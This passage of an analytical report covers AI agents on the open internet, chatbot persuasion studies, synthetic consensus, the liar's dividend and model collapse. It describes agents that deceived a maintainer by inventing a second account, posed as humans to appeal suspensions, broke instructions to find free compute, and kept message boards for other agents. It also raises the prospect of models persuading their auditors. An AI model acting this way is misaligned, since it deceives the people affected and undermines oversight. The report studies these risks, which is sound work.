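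This explanation fits the PyPI package fairly well, since Anthropic had told the agent something false about its surroundings. AISI's case is harder to explain this way. Missing a hazard can explain running a destructive command, but not inventing a second person to support the first. In a number of runs, AISI had mistakenly given agents the wrong instructions, which led them to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution, but some agents behaved the same way with the right instructions. AISI had not told any of the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had thought this unnecessary for models with safety training.

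It is also uncertain whether the agent understood that the people were real. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* quotes reasoning in which the agent first considered that the whole internet might be simulated, and later wrote that the consequences were real because GitHub was real. AISI regards the evidence as mixed and could not determine when the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people. The difference hardly matters to the people affected, since Demir would have faced the same two accounts either way.

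The sceptics' point about goals is well supported. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing aims of their own, and AISI concluded that its agent deceived people as a by-product of trying to finish the task. These incidents are therefore evidence that capable agents will sometimes deceive to achieve an assigned goal. It is an extrapolation to say that an unaligned AI would deceive for a goal of its own, though it could use the same tactics.

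In an interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation, the security technologist Bruce Schneier compared the responsibility of whoever releases an agent to that of an owner whose dog bites someone. That principle applies to every case here with a known operator, but not to a system without one.

### What a lasting campaign would need

To keep publishing for months without human support, an AI system would need computing power, money, accounts, a way to survive discovery, and an audience. Agents have clearly obtained accounts by themselves. The evidence on the rest is partial or negative.

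**Computing power** is the largest gap. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* cites an evaluation, highlighted by the independent AI testing organisation METR, in which Claude Opus 4.6 used up its prepaid credits for an online service. It then found free computing elsewhere, although it recognised that this broke its instructions. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers. But finding spare capacity for a task is much easier than keeping a large model running, which takes a copy of its weights and a steady supply of specialised hardware. Anthropic reports that its models did not copy themselves out in any of its three incidents. AISI could end its episode by shutting down its own machines. An agent built on a model whose weights are freely available would not have to steal them, but it would still need somewhere to run.

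No agent in these reports obtained money. The Mythos 5 agent that published the package needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. It tried and failed to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. It then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, so the lack of money only delayed the attack. Money would matter more to a system that had to rent its own computers.

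**Accounts** were much easier to obtain. Agents registered email addresses and accounts on PyPI and GitHub, and passed tests meant to keep out automated users. According to Herald Business, one agent posted an access key on a public notepad, after which others used the same GitHub account. One wrote guidance on sharing it, which advised waiting ten minutes between changes. When GitHub suspended accounts, an agent posed as a human and appealed. These episodes lasted only days, so they do not show how long an agent could keep replacing accounts once a platform was looking for it.

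As for **surviving discovery**, the agent on GitHub edited its earlier activity after Demir's warning and considered returning under a new name, but its activity ended when AISI stopped it. Its notes could still remain for other agents to read. Similarly, agents at OpenAI had been using a software repository as a message board. OpenAI rebuilt the repository on 4 July after an outage, which erased the board, but agents had set it up again by 8 July. In both places, this depended on people continuing to start new agents, which could find the messages or recreate the board. An agent may also go on for longer because nobody notices it. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, and neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had detected anything.

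The agents used places that readers or machines were already monitoring, and none built an audience of its own. The package ran on 15 systems, and the dispute over myNetwork involved only a few people. The speedrun post influenced more public work than either, and its content was accurate. A campaign to change public opinion would need to reach far more people, and none of these incidents tested that. However, two accounts made a careful reader doubt a correct finding for a while. He could settle the matter by running the code, but someone reading a claim about an election or a vaccine usually has no comparable test.

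## How broadcast content changes beliefs and weakens true signals

A large campaign can persuade people of something false, make one author look like many people, or lead readers to doubt true reports. Researchers have measured persuasion in large experiments. There is less evidence on the other two effects, and some of it is mathematical.

### How persuasive chatbots are

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

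Models persuaded best when they supplied a lot of facts. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving a model personal information about the participant, which has caused much public concern, added less than one point. The study estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing would add only about 1.6 points.

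Another method did more for small models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one the second model rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model that chose the replies was also a version of GPT-4o, which makes the method less useful to an AI system short of computing power.

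Models also tended to be less accurate in the settings where they were more persuasive. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence. They estimated that about 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce many facts quickly runs out of true ones.

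*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how many percentage points each human group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and how much further the AI moved it.

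| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the 56 debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It helped slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant. The AI normally sent 294 words almost instantly, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Its advantage over people therefore seems to come mostly from volume.

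The effect carried over to a real decision, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

In September 2026, a median of ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither group had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. People might talk to a chatbot many times in ten months, but neither study tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

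Broadcast content is also less persuasive than conversation. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word message written by AI moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model was 41% to 52% more persuasive. An AI system that only published pages would have the smaller effect, while one that answered comments might come closer to the larger one. In all these experiments, researchers chose the position the model argued for, so applying the results to an unaligned AI with its own aims is an extrapolation, though readers would respond to the same words in the same way.

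### Whether truth has an advantage

Polluted shared information would tend to correct itself if true claims were naturally more convincing than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether they are with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI model that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of these theories were rated false when fact-checked.

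A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The sizes of these two effects did not differ significantly, and ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it.

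Truth did have an advantage in other respects. Arguments against a theory changed 16% of participants' ratings by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. When a second conversation corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, belief fell below its starting level, though few people who read a false claim online are corrected so promptly. Participants were also more careful about what they would publish. The share who said they would post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. After they heard the case in favour, the share rose by at most 9 points with any model, which was not statistically significant.

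In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its success in promoting conspiracies fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its success against them hardly changed, at 11.0 points. Honest persuaders therefore lost little by sticking to the truth, which is somewhat reassuring given Christiano's concern about "asymmetric persuasion". But most of the theories were false, so they had plenty of evidence to use. They might do worse when the truth is complicated.

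This protection depends on whoever builds or instructs the model. One newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote conspiracies and lowered belief by 14 points even when told to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. An unaligned AI trying to mislead people would have no reason to restrict itself to the truth. Accurate statements can mislead too. Even the most accurate quarter of conversations without the truth instruction raised belief by about 11 points.

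*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions from science, logic and probability, and found that true answers had an advantage only among people who were already very confident. On this evidence, true claims have no general advantage in changing what people privately believe. They do better when people get a correction or have to decide what to say in public.

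### One author, many voices

People also judge a claim by how many others seem to accept it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about swarms of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's responses and need little human oversight. A swarm could spread one claim through communities that otherwise have little in common, creating synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree.

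Agreement is good evidence only if people reached their views separately. Suppose that *n* people each estimate some quantity, that their errors are typically the same size, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. If *r* is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1 they are identical. The average of these estimates is as reliable as the average of a smaller number of fully independent ones:

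effective number of independent voices = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from comparing variances, a standard measure of error. If one estimate has variance *v*, the average of *m* independent estimates has variance *v*/*m*, and the average of *n* estimates with correlation *r* has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, it is about 10. Adding another million people would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 10 here.

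A swarm can do more damage because all its accounts may repeat a single judgment. Suppose 100 independent people discuss a question and a swarm adds 900 accounts that all give the same estimate. A reader who weights all 1,000 accounts equally gets only as much information as about 1.2 independent people would provide, compared with 100 if the reader ignored the swarm. The harm could be greater still, because this calculation treats the repeated estimate as an honest mistake when it could be a deliberate lie.

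It is less clear that people would count the accounts this way. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes mixed results, including a study in which users did not treat agreement among several AI agents as a sign of reliability. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt suggestions from partners they took to be AI, but this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up much of the group. Discounting AI agents' suggestions helps only if people can recognise the agents, and a swarm would try to pass as human.

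Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms rank, moderate and profit from content. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched". The agent that vouched for its own code on GitHub shows that an agent may decide on its own to fake agreement, but a swarm of thousands that no human directs is still an extrapolation.

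The formula also shows why honest parties could not cancel out a swarm by running their own. A thousand fake supporters of a true claim would make it just as hard to learn what independent people think. Schroeder and colleagues add that platforms often reward outrage over careful argument.

### What a report is worth when some sources always agree

Pollution can weaken true reports without persuading anyone of anything false. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and honest sources report on it correctly 90% of the time. They assert the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false, so the likelihood ratio of an assertion is nine. A reader who sees one should multiply the odds of the claim by nine, which turns even odds into 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%.

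Now suppose that a share *s* of sources asserts the claim whether or not it is true, and that readers cannot tell these sources from honest ones. The likelihood ratio of an assertion becomes

(0.9(1 − *s*) + *s*) / (0.1(1 − *s*) + *s*).

| Share of sources that always assert the claim | Likelihood ratio | Probability after one assertion | Separate assertions needed to pass 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
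| 0 | 9 | 90% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 74% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% | 6 |

The honest sources are just as accurate in the last row as in the first. Their assertions deserve less weight only because a dishonest source could have made them too. The last column assumes that the reader picks a new source at random each time, so six assertions from accounts with one owner would not be enough.

Denials keep their full strength, since the dishonest sources never issue them. When half the sources are dishonest, one denial cancels about four assertions. A polluter that wanted only to cause confusion could have half of its sources assert the claim and half deny it. Assertions and denials would then each have a likelihood ratio of only 2.3.

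*s* is the share of the reports a reader comes across, not the share of accounts or pages that exist, so a million pages that nobody opens would leave it almost unchanged. The calculation assumes that the reader knows *s*. If half the sources are dishonest, a reader who trusts them all will be 90% sure after one assertion, when 63% would be right. A reader who assumes half the sources are dishonest when all are honest will be only 63% sure, when 90% would be right.

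### Why more information can leave people worse off

In theory, free extra information cannot harm an ideal reasoner, on average, provided they know how it came about. They can still choose the action they would have taken without it, and they will switch only when they expect to do better, so their expected result is at least as good as before. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved more generally that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision if and only if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second.

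The likelihood-ratio example is consistent with this, even though ideal readers lose accuracy as pollution grows. A reader who relies on one report is right 90% of the time when every source is honest, 80% when a quarter are dishonest, and 70% when half are. Even 70% is better than the 50% they would get by guessing, so the polluted report is still worth having. It is worth less than a clean one because the dishonest reports are mixed with the honest ones, and this mixing is noise in Blackwell's sense. If the dishonest sources were labeled, an ideal reader would ignore them and lose nothing. The theorem therefore rules out harm only from pollution that readers can separate from the other reports.

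Real readers often do not know how reliable a source is either. Jones and colleagues had people answer two-choice questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. An ideal reader who knew that an assistant was always wrong would simply choose the other answer and be right every time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people followed the assistant that was always wrong at least as often as the one that was always right. People reading about a distant war or the side effects of a new drug rarely get such feedback.

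Real readers need time to sort through extra information, and they cannot always disregard what turns out to be unreliable. In particular, they cannot ignore false claims that they do not notice. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

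### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone facing genuine evidence can benefit by claiming that it is fabricated. Chesney and Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies this to the International Criminal Court, where a commander confronted with a video of an unlawful order might say that somebody had cloned the voice. The claim can help the commander even if it never convinces the judges, presumably because the prosecution still needs time and experts to rebut it.

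*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the liar's dividend as a probability. If the audience thinks there is a 70% chance that a recording is genuine, the person in it has a 30% dividend. The dividend therefore depends on how common people believe fakes to be, which may differ greatly from how common they are. A polluter could increase it without convincing anyone that a fake is real, and so could news reports that exaggerate the problem.

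Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving four politicians through text or video, then read invented responses. Falsely calling a written story misinformation raised support for the politician more than staying silent or apologising did, but the tactic mostly failed against video.

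These results support only part of the theory. False claims of misinformation did not consistently make people doubt the scandal itself, and they generally did not reduce trust in the media. They worked at least as well as a simple denial, but if a simple denial does nearly as well, much of the benefit may come from denying the story rather than from people's fear of fakes. The claims could also help by giving supporters a reason to rally round, even if no one doubts the facts. In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the benefit. The weak result for video is the most likely to have changed, because convincing fake video has become easier to make since the study appeared in February 2024.

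A case from Sudan suggests that people do not simply accept such excuses. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a recording of himself, saying it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that public investigations found the recording authentic. In a survey, people distrusted both his statement and a post containing an actual deepfake, and his statement appears to have deceived fewer people than the post did.

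All of this evidence concerns politicians and other people, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. If an unaligned AI left traces of its activity, people might find it harder to agree that the AI had done anything if many of them believed that anyone can fake such traces. That would further weaken Christiano's reply that a majority can simply stop a dangerous minority.

### Whether limited reach makes the fears overblown

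Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier have argued that fears about AI misinformation are overblown, because reach and demand limit it more than supply does. On this view, making false content easier to produce changes little if most people never see it or don't want to read it.

Russia's Internet Research Agency ran an influence operation on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency may also have wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites similar evidence that exposure to fake news is concentrated among people who already agree with it. Fake news may therefore do less to make people believe fakes than to give them an excuse to reject genuine reports.

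The persuasion experiments fit this argument better than their headline results suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people's exposure to online content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each item, and that 14-minute text conversations are hard to reproduce when nobody is paying the participants. If a campaign got 2% of voters to have one such conversation, and each of them shifted by 12.9 points, average opinion across the electorate would shift by about a quarter of a point. If the effect then faded as it did in the experiments, less than a twentieth of a point would remain after ten months. Costello's participants were also reluctant to post conspiracy theories, which would slow the spread of false claims from one person to another.

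Other recent evidence suggests that reach has become a weaker limit. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics, so whoever controls what a popular chatbot says already has an audience. Polluters can also reach readers through search engines. In He and Govindan's test, Bing often ranked machine-written sites highly. Readers may not reject AI content even when they know its source, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

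The argument from limited demand also applies mainly to persuasion. People who have never read a fake report may still hear that fakes are everywhere and so trust genuine reports less. The experiments by Schiff and colleagues are evidence against a rapid general loss of trust, but each tested only brief exposure to a politician's claim, so they could not show what years of such claims would do.

An AI system outside human control may not need to reach many people. The agent on GitHub had to convince only one maintainer. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems with misaligned objectives could try to persuade the people responsible for auditing them, a small group that would already be reading what the systems wrote. But the participants in their research were members of the public discussing government policy or a gift of up to £1, and a trained auditor with access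 to the system's records may be much harder to persuade.

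## What happens when models train on other models' output

A web page with few readers has little influence on people, but it can still influence language models because the crawlers that collect training data pick it up too. AI text is most common on sites that few others link to, so later models learn partly from what earlier models wrote. Model collapse is the loss of quality or diversity that can follow when this happens repeatedly. Ordinary copying errors are enough to cause it, even if no one intends harm and the text contains no false claims. How bad it gets depends mainly on whether the original human text stays in the training data.

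### How rare cases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024) gives the standard account. It describes how errors build up over generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output.

The errors begin with sampling. Suppose a model has learned from medical reports that two in every 1,000 mention a certain rare tumour. If it writes 1,000 new reports, two will mention the tumour on average, but there is a 13.5% chance that none will (0.998 to the power of 1,000). If none do, a model trained on those reports would have no evidence that the tumour exists, and neither would any model trained on its output. Chance can also increase the number of mentions, but a later generation can still lose them all, and the generations trained on its output can't recover them.

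Fitting the next model adds more error, because the model may be too simple for its data. For example, if the data have two separate peaks but the model can produce only a single bell curve, its best fit spreads the curve over both peaks. This makes values in the gap look likely even if the data had almost none there. The training procedure can also add error, because it does not always find the best fit available.

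The next generation of models learns from examples that lack some real cases and include some invented ones, which aren't labeled as invented, and then adds its own errors. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

If each generation of models trains only on a fixed number of samples from the last one, all but one case will eventually disappear. The chance that a given case survives equals its share of the original data, so a case that made up 60% of the data would have a 40% chance of disappearing.

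But this could take a very long time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the time models take to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. The paper's formula implies that a word has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations if it occurred once, and about an 82% chance if it occurred ten times. A word that occurred 100 times would almost certainly survive. The formula treats language as a list of words drawn independently, so it leaves out grammar and facts.

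### Why the spread shrinks

Collapse also affects quantities that vary continuously, such as height. The simplest case is a bell curve, or Gaussian, with variance *σ*². Each generation draws *M* samples from the previous curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. The fitted mean is the samples' average, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from that mean.

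This fitted variance tends to be too small. If one measured from the true mean, the average squared distance would be *σ*² in expectation. The samples' own average lies closer to them than the true mean does, and measuring from it lowers the result by *σ*²/*M* in expectation. The expected variance after one generation is therefore *σ*²(1 − 1/*M*), and every further generation multiplies it by the same factor:

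expected variance after *n* generations = *σ*²(1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ.

With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original variance (0.99^100) remains after 100 generations. With a million samples per generation, 99.99% remains.

Dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M*, as Suresh and colleagues do, removes the bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any single run still shrinks towards zero. Suppose the variance is equally likely to rise or fall by half in each generation. The average change is zero, but one rise and one fall together leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original. The variance shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. Such runs also raise the average under maximum likelihood, where the median run keeps about 13% of its variance after 100 generations of 100 samples, compared with an average of 37%.

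The number of generations before the variance vanishes is roughly proportional to the number of samples, so sampling error alone would very slowly degrade models that learn from trillions of words.

Shumailov and colleagues also proved that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. *Context Collapse*, Ott's 2025 master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, shows that this result too is about averages, and that in any single run the distance almost certainly settles at a finite value. Ott also proves that the variance need not vanish if the number of samples grows fast enough, for example by doubling each generation. Adding a fixed number of samples each generation is not enough.

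### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They first trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. They trained the next generation of the model on these continuations, which together were as long as the original text.

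The researchers measured the result by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Training on the real text had lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on none of the real text, performance worsened. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by between 20 and 28 points. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the real text, and the damage was minor.

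The team probably made the collapse worse by generating text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random, so it discards unusual text before any sampling error occurs. They did rule out repetition as the cause, since perplexity roughly doubled when they penalised the model for repeating itself.

The more important objection is that developers have no obvious reason to throw away the original text each time. In this experiment, keeping even a tenth of it prevented most of the damage.

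### Replacing real data or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) directly compared these two policies. Each generation's output either replaces the earlier data or is added to the real data and all previous output.

They worked out the mathematics for a linear model, which predicts a number from *d* inputs. The first generation learns from *T* real examples. Each later batch has *T* examples labelled by the latest model, plus random noise of variance *σ*². Earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues had shown that if each batch replaces the last, the expected error after *n* generations is

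*σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if the batches accumulate, it is

*σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. Batch number *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the model 1/*i* as much. The error depends on the square of that movement, so the terms shrink as 1/*i*².

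The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error. It includes a third policy, in which developers discard the real data but make the synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated dataset would have been.

| Generation | Replace the data | Replace, with a growing synthetic collection | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

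The middle column grows slowly but without limit, so having more data is not enough by itself.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with each generation's output steadily worsened the models' predictions, while adding the output to the stories kept predictions as good or slightly improved them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the baseline was synthetic. Error also grew faster when the models generated text with less randomness, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

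Accumulation worked less well for images. In models trained on photographs of faces, error still rose with each generation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. Keeping the average error low may therefore not preserve some of the rarer features.

### Why researchers disagree about collapse

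In the linear model, accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit, but the extra data doesn't make the model more accurate. After 100 generations, the model has 100 times as much data as at the start, yet its error is 1.63 times as high. If all of that data had been real, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of its starting value.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse in this model as error that grows without limit, so accumulation avoids it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) defines it as error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give, and by that standard the same model has collapsed. Ott reports that Schaeffer and colleagues, in a 2025 review, found at least eight definitions in use. They also argued that many of the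 catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training set-ups.

The most alarming theoretical result is what Dohmatob and colleagues call "strong model collapse". As Ott summarises it, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, and larger models can make the problem worse under some conditions. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result on accumulation, which concerns whether errors pile up over generations rather than whether more data keeps helping.

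A model can also stop improving at a very low level of error. Suppose, in a much simpler case than the one in the proof, that the true value of some quantity is 100 and that synthetic examples put it at 110 on average. If 0.1% of the examples are synthetic, the average across all examples will be off by 0.01, or one part in 10,000, and adding more data with the same mixture will not correct it. The 0.1% figure is therefore alarming only if the synthetic examples are badly wrong or the task needs great precision.

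### Many models sharing one pool

Most of this research covers a single line of models, each trained on its predecessor's output. On the web, models from many developers train on one another's output, and Wu and colleagues worked out when such a network collapses.

They draw each model as a point, with an arrow to every model that learns from it. Points with no incoming arrows are stable sources, which include natural data and models that developers trained once on real data and never updated. A model is unstable if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source, as when it learns only from itself. Over many rounds, collapse affects unstable models and any model that receives their output, directly or through other models.

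In this theory, a supply of real data is therefore not enough to prevent collapse. In one of the paper's examples, a model collapses even though it learns from a stable source as well as from a model that trains only on its own output. A model can also avoid collapse without any real data of its own if everything it learns from traces back to a stable source.

The theory assumes that the arrows never change and that the rounds continue indefinitely, but a developer would probably notice a source getting steadily worse and stop using it. The theory also assumes that every model has the same target, so it does not cover a model that publishes falsehoods on purpose. Wu and colleagues checked their results on simulated data and on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images, which are very different from web text.

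Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, treats the same problem as an epidemic. Contaminated models "infect" collections of text, which then infect the models that train on them. As with a disease, the spread depends on a number called *R*₀, and contamination persists if this is above one. Wang's formula is

*R*₀ = √[(*β*_D × *β*_M) / ((*γ*_D + *μ*_D) × (*γ*_M + *μ*_M))].

Here D stands for data and M for models. The two *β*s are the rates at which each becomes contaminated, the *γ*s are the rates at which people clean or retrain them, and the *μ*s are the rates at which old ones fall out of use. Wang's three scenarios give *R*₀ values of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63. In the middle scenario, bringing *R*₀ down to one by removing contaminated data faster would require about an eightfold increase in the removal rate.

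Wang acknowledges that these values are illustrative. The contamination rate for text comes from six estimates of how common AI writing is, and the removal rate comes from a rough guess that 12% of platforms use detectors. Wang also counts a collection as infected only when it contains enough synthetic text to measurably harm the models trained on it. It is unclear whether any large web collection has reached that point, and the work on accumulation suggests that a collection that keeps its original text may not reach it.

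Wang also ran small experiments with GPT-2, an old language model from OpenAI, on Wikipedia text and Shakespeare. More contamination did more damage. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct, a simple measure of variety, fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Drawing the synthetic text from several models instead of one helped slightly when all the training text was synthetic, though the evidence was weak, and didn't help when only half was. Having many different chatbots therefore probably doesn't offer much protection.

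### Rare findings in medical records

Losing rare cases matters most in fields such as medicine, where a diagnosis may depend on an unusual detail. He, Xiang and colleagues trained models on several kinds of medical record, including 216,307 radiology reports (*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, 2026). Each new generation started from the same general-purpose model and learned only from the reports the previous one had written.

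The models' vocabulary for radiology reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200 in four generations. Masses, nodules and fractures vanished completely from the sample the researchers examined. The models mostly kept the commonest diagnoses, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. (The paper's abstract lists effusions, or build-ups of fluid, among the findings that vanished, but its radiology results list them among the survivors.)

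Ordinary quality checks could miss the damage. In one set of clinical notes, the models' perplexity (a measure of how poorly they predict text) rose from 17 to 787 on real text, even as they became more confident in their own synthetic text. A hospital that tested a model on recent, partly synthetic records might think the model was improving. In another test, after Qwen3-8B trained on notes about glaucoma patients, its vocabulary more than tripled, but many of the new words were irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

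He et al. report that the rate of false reassurance, in which a model's report misses a serious condition, tripled to 40%. Doctors who did not know which generation of model had written each document found the documents useless after two generations.

These results show what could happen without safeguards. According to figures that He and colleagues cite, 31.5% of American hospitals had already deployed generative AI in clinical work. But hospitals still have their older records, and doctors still write or correct many new ones. When the researchers mixed real records back in and filtered the synthetic ones for quality, the models kept much more of their variety. Generating more synthetic records did not help. The danger is greatest where a model has few real records to learn from, or where staff approve AI drafts without reading them closely.

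### How much this threatens the largest models

None of these experiments used a realistic mixture of web text. Most used small models, and the worst results came from experiments that removed all the real data.

| Study | Training material | Real data after the first generation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Wikipedia text | None, or 10% | 125 million parameters |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Children's stories, molecules, faces | None, or all | Language models of up to 125 million parameters |
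| He and colleagues | Medical records and images | None in the main text experiments | Language models of up to 8 billion parameters |
| Wang | Wikipedia text, Shakespeare | Varied | GPT-2 |
| Wu and colleagues | Simulated data, small images | Depends on the network | Mostly simple statistical models |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Llama 3, a Meta model from 2024, learned from 15 trillion tokens, about 32,000 times as many as TinyStories contains. Sampling error shrinks as the data grow, so it affects the large models less. Errors from the models' shared tendencies, such as overusing certain phrases or cheerful prose, would not shrink in the same way.

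Developers also deliberately train models on synthetic text. In knowledge distillation, for example, a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher", and it can do well even if a model wrote all of its training labels. This is consistent with the collapse experiments because the student is copying a better model, and the copying usually stops after a step or two. Developers can also check synthetic text before using it. Ott describes systems in which a separate checker accepts or rejects each generated passage. If the checker is reliable, as when a program verifies a mathematical proof, its decisions add information that the original model did not have.

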